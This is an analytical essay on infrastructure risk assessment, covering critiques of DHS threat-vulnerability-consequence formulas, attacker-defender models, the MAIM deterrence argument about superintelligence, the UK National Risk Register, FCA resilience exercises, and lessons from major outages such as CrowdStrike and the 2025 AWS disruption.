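The department's 2006 assessment of biological terrorism had a deeper problem, because it treated terrorists' choices like equipment failures. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way, which DHS had borrowed from the study of nuclear reactor accidents. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* counts 17 stages in the tree. Experts supplied probabilities for all of them, including those at which terrorists make a choice. Unlike a reactor pump, which fails at some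 rate whatever engineers expect, a terrorist picks a target for a reason.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) summarize the findings of a council committee on which they served. They argue that multiplying many small probabilities made serious threats look negligible. If analysts had used the method before September 2001, they would have multiplied a small probability for the target by a small probability for the weapon and dismissed the risk.

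This is only partly right. If there are thousands of possible attacks, each one should have a low probability, and their probabilities still add up to the total. The error comes from comparing scenarios that analysts have divided at different levels of detail. Suppose one kind of attack accounts for 10 percent of the total risk and analysts split it into 100 equal variants. Each variant then accounts for 0.1 percent and ranks below an undivided kind of attack that accounts for 1 percent.

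The committee's more serious complaint was that experts had to guess what terrorists would choose. It wrote in its draft report that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) also reports mathematical and statistical mistakes that corrupted the results. The department had rescaled its risk estimates to add up to 1 without publishing the number it divided them by, so readers could see which threats ranked highest but not whether any was large enough to justify spending money on it.

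DHS responded with a note it had commissioned from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. They accept that terrorists adapt, and propose that analysts estimate probabilities under the present defenses and re-estimate them after each new defense. They add that experts can often say which of two attacks is more likely even when they cannot say how likely either one is.

The department also polled seven experts. Five agreed that methods of this kind are useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to add other methods rather than replace these. The department asked about the approach in general, so the answers are not evidence that it had applied the approach well in 2006.

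In 2010 the council recommended that DHS keep threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organize information, but said that simply multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism.

### Two sites and one defense

Suppose a successful attack costs $100 million at site A and $60 million at site B. In the past, 80 percent of attacks were on A and 20 percent on B, and all succeeded. The defender can afford to protect one site, which cuts an attacker's chance of success there from 100 to 30 percent.

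With no protection, the expected loss from the next attack is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92.

If the defender protects A, the formula gives

0.8 × 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 36.

Protecting B would lower the expected loss only to 83.6, so the defender protects A and expects to save 56.

An attack on A now causes an average loss of 30, while an attack on B still causes 60. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible therefore switches to B, and the defender saves 32 rather than 56. If the protection cost 40, it was not worth buying, although a saving of 56 would have justified it.

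The defender may not know whether the attacker will switch. If the chance of that is q, the expected loss is

36 + 24q,

so protection that costs 40 pays for itself only if q is below two thirds.

The formula did lead to the better choice of site, because protecting B would have left the attacker free to cause a loss of 100 at A. It works less well if the defender can divide the budget. Suppose each tenth of the budget spent at a site lowers the chance of a successful attack there by 7 percentage points. With the old threat shares, spending everything on A still scores best under the formula. But if the attacker can switch sites, the defender does best by spending 73 percent on A and 27 percent on B, which makes the expected loss about 49 at either site. If the whole budget goes to A, the attacker switches to B and the expected loss is 60.

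Ezell and von Winterfeldt could reply that analysts should update the threat shares once A is protected. With new shares of 0 and 100 percent, the formula correctly gives 60. But to find those shares, analysts must work out what the attacker would prefer. The committee had asked them to do exactly that, so the two sides were closer than their exchange suggests.

### What the attacker knows

The formula can also fail when its terms are correlated. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticizes using it to set priorities for protection, with examples from a framework that DHS used.

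Correlation can reverse a ranking. Imagine two data centers that would each cost 100 to lose and each have a 10 percent yearly chance of being attacked. The first has guards half the time. Attacks always fail when the guards are there and always succeed when they are not, so its average vulnerability is 50 percent and its score is 5. The second has a constant vulnerability of 70 percent and a score of 7. But an attacker who waits for the guards to leave will always succeed at the first data center, so its true risk is 10.

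Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that attackers may react to the risk assessment itself. If a defender ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely, an attacker who sees the list might avoid the top two, expecting strong defenses, and the bottom two, expecting to fail. The attacker then chooses the third, and the ranking is wrong because the attacker read it. A different attacker, unsure what would work, might try whatever the defender considers most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would correctly predict the attack.

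Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker chooses between plan X, with a 30 percent chance of success, and plan Y, with a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or prepare lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

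An attacker who knows only these odds chooses Y, but one who can find out in advance whether Y will work chooses X whenever Y would fail. The table shows the expected deaths.

| What the attacker can check in advance | Defender prepares heavily for Y | Defender prepares lightly for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether Y will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

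Brown and Cox compare the two defenses for the middle row, and the other rows follow from their assumptions. A defender who knows that the attacker can check nothing should prepare for Y. A defender who is unsure of this should consider preparing for both, which reduces the worst result from 342,000 deaths to 144,000. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of choice, called robust optimization, when the defender cannot tell what the attacker knows.

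Better information can also discourage an attacker. In 28 percent of cases, an attacker who can check both plans will find that neither would work and will not attack.

Even accurate records of past attacks can mislead defenders. In the following hypothetical history from Brown and Cox, the attackers know which of their teams are well trained, but the defender does not.

| Successes out of attempts | Method 1 | Method 2 |
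|---|---|---|
| All teams | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Well-trained teams | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Other teams | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The defender sees only the top row and strengthens the defenses against method 1. But both kinds of team succeed about twice as often with method 2. Method 1 has the better overall record because the attackers mostly gave it to their best teams. If those teams now switch to method 2, the defender's investment will make successful attacks more common.

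The 91 percent comes from only 11 attempts, so a real attacker might not trust it either. But the example shows a problem with using counts of past intrusions to decide how to protect data centers, because those counts partly reflect which targets the most skilled attackers preferred.

### Attacker-defender models

Critics of the formula proposed a different kind of calculation, in which the analyst works out the attacker's best choice instead of estimating its probability. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, describe models with three decisions in a fixed order. The defender chooses what to protect. The attacker sees this and chooses what to attack. The operator then runs what is left of the system as cheaply as possible. In symbols, the defender solves

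min over defenses ( max over attacks ( min over ways of operating ( cost ) ) ).

The analyst solves this from the inside out. The first step is to find the operator's best response to each combination of defense and attack, such as sending electricity along other lines. The analyst then finds the attack that would do the most damage against each defense despite that response, and chooses the defense that keeps this damage lowest. Because the analyst finds the worst attack for each defense, the method accounts for substitution.

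Brown and colleagues tested the method on a hypothetical power grid with 69 lines, where the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour in unmet demand. The best plan reduced the cost of the worst remaining attack to $421,000 an hour, and it protected only two of the four lines cut in the original attack. A planner might reasonably protect all four of those lines and then the best four of the rest, but this left losses of $538,000 an hour, almost 28 percent higher than under the best plan.

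The result also counts against the ranked lists of sites that risk scores produce. Ranking sites makes sense only if a defender with more money should keep the same priorities and add the next one. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town that can afford one bomb-disposal truck and puts it in the center. With two trucks, the town might do better to station them in two other places and leave the center empty.

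Cox also recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The council's 2010 review urged DHS to adopt similar methods. Many of these recommendations come from overlapping groups, so they are not independent endorsements, though that does not make the mathematics wrong. Gerald Brown helped develop the models at the Naval Postgraduate School, served on the 2008 committee, and wrote the 2011 critique with Cox.

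The models also make assumptions, including that the defender knows what the attacker wants. Suppose site B is a famous building and the attacker cares only about publicity. An analyst who assumes the attacker wants to maximize damage will protect A, and the attack on B will cause a loss of 60. Protecting B would have reduced the expected loss to 18.

The models also assume that the attacker knows the system perfectly. Brown and colleagues defend this as prudent, because an attacker who knows less cannot do more damage. But a defender who plans this way may pay for protection against attacks that no real group could organize. The defender also gives up the advantage of hidden defenses, which Brown and colleagues consider valuable.

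Analysts also assume that they can measure damage on a single scale. Unmet demand is a reasonable measure for a power grid. For a data center, they could count lost hours of computing, but an hour of computing for hospital records would then count the same as an hour for video generation. If they used Lloyd's measure, which is based on online orders, the attacker in the model would target services for manufacturers, and the recommended defenses would do little for hospitals.

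The models don't include the probability of an attack, so they can show how to spend a budget but not how large it should be. They were also difficult to solve for large systems in 2006. *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) addressed this problem for a transportation network.

### When the attacker is a rival state

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the idea of an adapting adversary to competition between countries. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper is about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

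Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state about to build such a system would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none will try to get far ahead. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers, and then to wider hostilities. They consider physical strikes probably unnecessary, but give no probability for any step. This scenario is a cascade of government decisions, and its links are what Rinaldi and colleagues call logical dependencies.

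The chance that covert sabotage leads to wider hostilities depends heavily on the probability of each step. If each of the three steps has a 30 percent chance, the chance that all three happen is 2.7 percent. At 60 percent each, it is 22 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" among the leading AI powers. Their precedents only partly support this. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. But the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union was not adopted either. These cases suggest that governments think about such attacks more often than they carry them out.

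The strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 and on Yandex's in October 2026 show that data centers can become targets. Both happened during armed conflicts, in Yandex's case amid retaliation between Russia and Ukraine, so they are weak evidence of what a state would do in peacetime to stop a rival's AI project.

### Whether the standoff would hold

A state might decide that superintelligence is worth the risk of sabotage. Suppose it values success at 100 and would lose 20 if a rival disabled the project. Going ahead benefits the state on average unless the rival has at least an 83 percent chance of stopping it. If the state values success at 1,000, that threshold rises to 98 percent. Sabotage therefore has to be more reliable to deter a state that sees superintelligence as more valuable, although a state that fears losing control of its own system will value success less.

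Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to be reliable because data centers are hard to protect. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and insiders and hackers could still damage the project. They add that if a state protected its data centers, rivals could threaten targets unrelated to AI. This is the same switch from site A to site B, and it could be worse for civilians than an attack on the data center.

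They suggest that states keep the standoff stable by agreeing not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972. This conflicts with Al Neyadi and the American Security Project, who want governments to protect data centers better. Stronger protection against criminals and terrorists benefits a bank or hospital that uses a cloud region, but a rival government might see some of the same measures as preparation for a race to superintelligence.

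Rivals also have to distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones. Suppose a state expects a loss of 100 if a dangerous project goes ahead, and a loss of 10 from retaliation if it attacks. It then has a reason to attack any project it thinks has more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If its estimates are accurate, as many as nine out of ten of the projects it attacks near that threshold will be harmless.

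In reply, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states open their data centers to inspection, so that rivals can tell a destabilizing project from ordinary AI services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site follows the rules, without revealing secrets, though Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative.

They reject a voluntary pause in AI development partly because no one could verify it, but the standoff they describe also works better with verification. They answer that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. It is uncertain whether a threat would make a government more open or more secretive. A government that expects rivals to attack any project they can find has a reason to hide the next one.

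Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large AI data centers far from cities, so that an attack would not endanger residents. But if a data center also runs payment or patient record systems, people hundreds of miles away would still lose access to them. Separating training from everyday services would help more, but the operator could no longer move chips between them.

A state could also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage, or sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want the leading powers to make the escalation ladder clear to one another in advance and to keep advanced chips away from extremists and rogue states. They concede that MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, depends on rational decision-makers.

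Like the risk rankings in Brown and Cox's examples, their theory could also change the behavior it describes. According to the theory, states need only recognize their shared situation for the standoff to work, so it becomes self-fulfilling if governments read it and hold back. But a government that reads it may instead decide to sabotage its rivals before they can sabotage it, and the theory will then have helped cause the escalation it is meant to prevent.

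Clancy and Naugle's model of competing countries could help analysts explore such reactions, but they would first need to quantify how each government responds to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for inspections and other agreements, and do not expect it to last for decades. Its success would therefore depend partly on whether governments used that time.

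## The UK risk register and simulated attacks on the financial sector

The British government also estimates how likely attacks are, and it publishes many of the results. Its financial regulators instead tell firms to assume that a disruption has already happened and to work out how long customers would go without a service.

The UK government publishes its estimates in the *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. This edition came out on 14 July 2026 and contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

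### How a threat gets its place on the grid

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials write a reasonable worst case for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version after they exclude highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood that hits a large urban area and cuts off electricity, telecommunications and other services for several weeks. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the risks, partly to prevent groupthink.

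Officials then estimate how likely the scenario is over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for attacks because malicious threats change faster. They also score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The two results place the risk on a grid with likelihood columns of under 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and over 25 percent.

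Because the periods differ, the same column can represent different annual likelihoods. A 5 to 25 percent chance over five years is about 1 to 6 percent a year, but over two years it is about 3 to 13 percent a year. An attack is therefore roughly two and a half times as likely in a given year as a flood at the same point in the same column.

### Data centers, cloud services and cyberattacks

The 2026 edition adds two entries on data infrastructure, for a cyberattack and for disruption. A third new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The table shows where these risks are on the grid, along with an older kind of threat that could also affect data centers.

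| Risk | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on data infrastructure | 5–25% in two years | Moderate |
| Conventional attack on infrastructure | 1–5% in two years | Significant |
| National disruption to data infrastructure | 5–25% in five years | Significant |
| Digital resilience failure | 5–25% in five years | Significant |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarizes the cyberattack scenario. Attackers steal data and disrupt one or more colocation data centers, where companies rent space for their own machines. Disaster recovery takes days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years. A "moderate" impact here means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

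That cost is low compared with Lloyd's estimate of $14.7 billion for losing the largest cloud provider in the United States. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, so a crude British equivalent would be $1.8 billion, before allowing for the growth of cloud services since 2018. The register's figure may be reasonable for the loss of a few buildings but is probably too low for the loss of a major provider.

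The public register reserves its top impact rating, catastrophic, for risks such as a new pandemic, a national power outage and the loss of drinking water. Cyberattacks are rated two levels lower. The government keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the public version, so the classified assessment may include something worse.

Cloud services have no separate entry in the guide's list of the most significant risks. The loss of a cloud region would presumably count as national disruption to data infrastructure or as a digital resilience failure. The guide discusses AI mainly as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier, and as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that officials assess separately. None of the new entries specifically covers hospitals or banks losing AI services they rely on.

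Data infrastructure got its own entries in the UK's National Risk Register only in 2026, almost two years after the government had designated data centers as critical national infrastructure. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) included the failure of the electricity transmission system and the simultaneous loss of all fixed and mobile communications. According to IT Pro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, the 2023 edition assessed 89 risks and used the WannaCry ransomware attack as context for a cyberattack on the health system. The 2025 edition mentioned AI as a chronic risk, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

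Even the words for the probabilities can confuse readers. The guide calls a 5 to 25 percent chance of a pandemic "High", while Infosecurity Magazine calls the same chance of a cyberattack on data centers "highly unlikely". Both descriptions are defensible, because 10 percent is high for a national disaster and low for an ordinary event. A hospital manager who saw only one of them could easily misjudge the risk.

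### One version of each risk

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee criticized the assessment behind the register for its short time horizon, secrecy and weak treatment of risks that cascade or occur together. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method for the government at about the same time. It recommended that officials study several scenarios for each risk, look further ahead, and give more weight to impact and preparedness when setting priorities.

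One scenario may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that an attack on data centers could cause an outage of one of three lengths.

| Length of outage | Chance in two years | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 20% | £300 million | £60 million |
| One week | 4% | £2 billion | £80 million |
| Two months | 0.5% | £20 billion | £100 million |

If officials choose the one-week outage as the reasonable worst case, the register will show only a third of the expected loss. They might well exclude the two-month outage as a highly unlikely extreme, although it contributes more to the expected loss than either of the other outages. The choice also determines where the risk appears on the grid, since each outage belongs in a different column.

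Separate entries also make combined events look rarer than they are. Suppose a power network and a cloud region each have a 5 percent chance of failing in the next two years. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same week is about 1 in 40,000. But suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of a conflict in which an adversary has a 50 percent chance of disabling both in one week. The chance of losing both is then at least 1 in 100. Readers can't work this out from the two entries, because neither includes the conflict.

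A short period also makes rare attacks look negligible. An attack with a 0.1 percent chance each year belongs in the lowest column because its chance over two years is just under 0.2 percent, but over fifty years it is about 5 percent. Officials have a good reason to use a short period, since nobody knows who Britain's adversaries will be in 2076, but that uncertainty does not make the long-term threat small.

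The government has since changed several of these features. It lengthened the period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five. But the period for attacks is still two years, so this change does not help with a rare attack on a data center. The government now analyzes chronic risks separately, and when it published the 2023 edition, it promised to be more open about the risks the country faces. The 2026 guide also advises organizations to consider how their plans would work if, for example, power and water failed at the same time.

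### How a grid can rank risks wrongly

Cox, who also criticized the American risk formula, argues in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that grids of this kind can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. The British grid can do this too. To see how, we can assume that a moderate impact costs between £100 million and £1 billion, and a significant one between £1 billion and £10 billion.

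- **Risk A** has a 24 percent chance and would cost £900 million, so the expected loss is £216 million.
- **Risk B** has a 6 percent chance and would cost £1.1 billion, so the expected loss is £66 million.

Both risks are in the 5 to 25 percent column, but B is one row higher because it costs slightly more than £1 billion. An official who used the grid to set priorities would deal with B first, although the expected loss from A is more than three times as large.

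Two risks in the same square can differ even more. The expected loss in the square for a 5 to 25 percent chance and a moderate impact ranges from £5 million to £250 million. Cox found that grids can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when frequent risks are mild and rare ones are severe. Outages often follow that pattern, since brief ones are much more common than long ones.

Supporters of grids can argue that officials seldom know whether a chance is 6 percent or 24 percent, and that a rough picture is more honest than an exact figure. That argument is better support for using a grid to introduce people to 95 risks than for using one to divide a budget. Officials could show their uncertainty by giving ranges, as they do for the digital outage. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the outage's likelihood runs from 1 percent to over 25 percent and its impact from moderate to catastrophic.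 If catastrophic losses start at £10 billion, the expected loss could be anywhere from £1 million to more than £2.5 billion. With a range that wide, officials need to study the risk further before they rank it.

### Starting from the disruption

Britain's financial regulators avoid much of this problem by not asking how likely an attack is. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, banks, insurers and certain other firms have to identify their important services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest or worst disruption they will accept. The firms had until March 2025 to show they could stay within these limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios.

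A firm can also work backward from a breach of the limit to find what would cause it, a method called reverse stress testing. Insurers' stress tests instead start with a given event and estimate the claims that would follow.

Suppose a bank sets a tolerance of 24 hours for payment outages and then loses its cloud region. It needs 2 hours to decide to move, 6 hours to start machines elsewhere, 8 hours to copy back its data and 4 hours to check the accounts, so customers can pay again after 20 hours. Working backward from the limit, the bank finds that copying can take at most 12 hours. It now knows to test its copying speed, and that test is useful whether the region fails because of a flood, a software fault or a drone.

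This removes the need to predict an adversary's choice, which was a major difficulty for the American formula. It also matters less if attackers switch methods, because the bank prepares for the loss of the service rather than for one way of causing it.

A bank still needs a rough probability to decide how much to spend on backups, and calling a scenario "plausible" is also a judgment of likelihood. If the bank considers the loss of two regions at once implausible, it may never find out that losing both would breach its limit.

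The method also leaves a problem that no bank can detect on its own. Suppose several identical banks use the same backup provider. Each has 400 terabytes of data and can copy at most 50 terabytes an hour, while the provider can deliver 200 terabytes an hour in total. A bank that tests its backup alone needs 8 hours, as planned, and passes. If six banks need the backup at once, each takes 12 hours to copy its data and only just meets its limit. With seven banks, copying takes 14 hours, so payments return after 26 hours and all seven breach their limits.

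In July 2026, the Treasury designated four international cloud companies as "critical third parties", according to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026). Regulators can now collect information from these companies and test their resilience, though each bank remains accountable for the services it buys. In the example, a regulator could ask the provider how many banks it can restore at once.

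New technology adds dependencies to this list. In a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2026), which regulates financial firms and markets in Britain, advised firms to consider AI-enabled defenses that can keep up with AI-driven attacks. If a bank runs such a defense in the same cloud region as its payments, it could lose both at once.

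### The simulated attack on cables and satellites

In an exercise with around 120 leaders from finance, government and defense, the FCA and the Ministry of Defence tested how well firms understand shared dependencies. In the scenario described in the FCA's *Defence, Security, and Resilience Lab*, an adversary sends false satellite navigation signals across a region, several undersea cables are damaged, and a cyberattack hits a landing station, where an undersea cable comes ashore.

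The scenario could have effects similar to those of a destroyed data center, although it does not include one. Staff at a British bank could lose access to a cloud region abroad that is still working normally. Financial firms also use precise time from satellite signals to record the order of trades, so a trading firm might have to stop trading even if all its computers and cables still worked.

Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, spoke about the exercise at a defense investment summit in London on 1 December 2026. YAC News reports him as saying that many of the plans firms had made on their own fell apart once the simulated attack began. The FCA's written findings, which it published on 7 September, are less dramatic but more specific about where the weaknesses are:

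- Firms understood their own vulnerabilities better than the ones they shared with others. Several might use the same cable route, software or hardware supplier without realizing it.
- Backup systems might share a point of failure with the main system, or be unable to carry the extra traffic in an emergency.
- Parts of the financial system rely on technology companies based abroad.
- Power and telecommunications, on which every firm depends, are outside the sector's control.

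The findings do not include how many plans failed, how long services would have been down, or whether any firm would have breached an impact tolerance. The FCA summarized a discussion among senior people, which can reveal that two banks share a supplier but not how quickly their machines would restart. Outsiders also cannot check the details, because the exercise took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without identifying who said it.

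The FCA says it chose the scenario to frame the discussion and that the scenario "doesn’t reflect any prediction or risk assessment". The exercise is evidence of gaps in firms' plans, but it doesn't indicate whether anyone will cut the cables.

The FCA also published questions for firms to ask themselves. One is whether a backup would still work if other firms needed the same provider, which is the problem the seven banks had. Others are whether the firm is a single point of failure for other firms, and how it would communicate if the whole sector were in trouble. The questions are not requirements, so firms can ignore them.

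### Why firms wait

Firms at the exercise wanted clearer information about threats before they committed money. Rathi called this an instinct to delay and compared it to British employers' hesitation over air raid precautions in March 1939. He is right that certainty may never come, because even twenty years without an attack would be consistent with a yearly chance of one as high as 14 percent.

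But some of the delay may have a cause that better intelligence would not remove. Suppose a new cable route costs £12 million and would save each of ten banks £2 million in expected losses. Together they would save £20 million, so the cable is worth building. But no single bank would pay for it alone, even if it knew the risk accurately. The banks would have to agree to share the cost, or a regulator or the government would have to make them.

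The speech excerpt in Crowdfund Insider's *The Danger Of Waiting For Certainty* (2026) offers more help with information than with money. More than 40 percent of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party. New reporting rules that take effect in 2027 should help the regulator see which suppliers many firms share. Rathi also wants more joint testing, and gives the example of work on "bare-metal recovery", in which a firm rebuilds its systems on blank machines, by the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for risks to the whole financial system.

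The FCA does not plan to make cyber insurance compulsory, but Rathi sees a case for asking the boards of significant businesses to decide explicitly whether to buy it. He also warned firms not to expect a government bailout. The warning could encourage firms to prepare if they believe it, but a bank that thinks it is too important to fail might reasonably doubt that the government would let it close after an attack by a foreign state.

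### Parliament's criticism in November 2026

Two weeks before Rathi's speech, another House of Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, published a broader criticism. *Are we ready?* (2026) concludes that the government "appears complacent" and that the country is underprepared. The committee's main complaint about planning, similar to one its predecessor made in 2021, is that plans deal with a power outage, a water shortage or a cyberattack, but not with several emergencies that happen together or cause one another.

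The committee also cites more than 90,000 attempted cyberattacks a year on Britain's defense system. This figure is less informative because, like a count of intrusions, it is a poor guide to how likely a serious outage is.

*British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the committee also criticized the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had been in development for more than five years and faced a major vote eight days later. The committee wanted the bill to cover more organizations and wanted regulators to have enough staff and money to enforce it. Broader rules could cover suppliers that no bank inspects, but they would not by themselves establish whether a shared backup has enough capacity.

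In a survey by the security company NCC Group, 51 percent of MPs said that Britain was failing to keep pace with cyber risks, and 47 percent thought it unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*). These figures measure political concern rather than preparedness, since most MPs have no special knowledge of how well a data center or a water company could recover. NCC Group also sells security services, so it benefits when people worry about attacks.

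The committee's most useful proposal for cascade analysis is regular stress testing across sectors, one of the key recommendations in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). Banks cannot properly test their dependence on electricity and telecommunications without the companies that supply them. A joint test might reveal that a telecommunications company plans to restore a bank's connection on the second day, while the bank assumes it will be back within an hour.

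## What accidental outages show about the size of cascades

A large accidental outage tests many organizations at once, which few exercises can do. It shows which fallbacks worked, how long repairs took and roughly what the outage cost. Four recent outages are big enough to compare with the scenarios.

The timelines of these outages are more reliable than the estimates of their losses. Two of the estimates come from Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, and one comes from CEOE, Spain's main business federation. Nobody totaled the losses from the affected organizations' own accounts.

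| Accident | Cause | Duration | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Faulty security update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers | Update live for 78 minutes; repairs took days | $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft (Parametrix) |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Excess voltage in southern Spain disconnected power plants | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | €1.6 billion for Spain (CEOE) |
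| Daejeon fire, September 2025 | Battery fire in a South Korean government data center | Fire burned for about 22 hours; many systems were down for weeks | Officials counted 709 systems offline rather than a sum of money |
| Amazon outage, October 2025 | Software fault in the Virginia cloud region | 14.5 hours | $500 million to $650 million for American companies (Parametrix) |

### An update and a fire

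CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update quickly, but many crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines, hospitals and banks all lost computers at the same moment, a common-cause failure, but recovered at different speeds. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the changes, and estimated that the outage cost it about $500 million. Its main rivals recovered sooner. An analyst who knew only that every airline used the same security software would not have predicted most of this difference.

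In Daejeon, the fire destroyed 96 government systems, and staff shut down hundreds more. Citizens lost access to online government services, and the post office suspended some of its services. The fire also destroyed an online drive with 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no outside backup because officials considered it too large to copy. A week later, only about a fifth of the systems were working. Officials expected to take about four weeks to rebuild the burned ones at another center in Daegu. Of the four accidents, this is the closest to a physical attack, because the operator had to replace equipment and could not recover some of the data.

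### Five links inside one company

The Amazon outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many of the company's other services use. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to a program that kept the database's internet addresses up to date. Amazon ran three copies of the program for reliability, each in a different availability zone. One copy fell behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list during a routine cleanup, which left the database with no address. The fault could only happen because two copies were working at once.

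Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in under three hours, but the outage continued for almost twelve more hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with them while the database was unreachable. When it tried to reconnect to all of them, the attempts expired before they could finish, and the retries made the queue longer. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they held back new requests and restarted parts of the system.

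The resulting backlog delayed network settings for newly started machines. Load balancers, which spread requests among machines, then marked some working equipment as faulty and took it out of service. This reduced the capacity of Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs. The trouble with Lambda and the load balancers disrupted Amazon's call-center service, bringing the chain of failures to five links.

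Van Eeten and colleagues studied news reports and found that most cascades stop quickly. A reporter would probably have recorded the AWS outage as a single failure at Amazon, followed by problems at its customers. heise online's *AWS Outage* lists the messaging service Signal among the affected services, along with Amazon's own video and music streaming. Cascades may therefore be short between companies and much longer inside one, where outsiders rarely see them.

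Machines already running kept running, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could use those instead. But some customers could not log in to the control panel for other regions, because the login depended on Virginia. Amazon's customer support site moved to another region as planned, then locked out legitimate users because it received invalid account data. Checking each region separately would not have revealed these links to customers or, apparently, to Amazon.

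### Powered data centers and missing traffic

During the Iberian blackout, data centers in Spain and Portugal switched to backup power and kept working. Traffic at four major exchange points, where networks pass data to one another, still fell by 33 to 70 percent. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, suggest that traffic fell because customers had no electricity for their own equipment.

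Two sets of measurements support this explanation. *When the Lights Went Out* (Hohlfeld) reports that traffic fell within minutes, far too soon for generators to have run out of fuel, and settled at levels normally seen overnight. People at home had no internet, but *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage* (Aben and de Kock, 2025) reports no significant change in the connections used by the monitoring system of RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe.

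A site-by-site analysis would have checked the data centers' batteries and generators and correctly predicted that they would stay on. It would have missed that a hospital or shop also needs its own power to use them. Mobile networks were only a temporary alternative. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency*, between half and all mobile users in many areas were offline several hours into the blackout, as batteries ran out. One telecommunications company had so much trouble refueling its generators that it turned to Portugal's civil protection authorities. Even if each company has a sound fuel contract, they may all depend on the same few delivery trucks.

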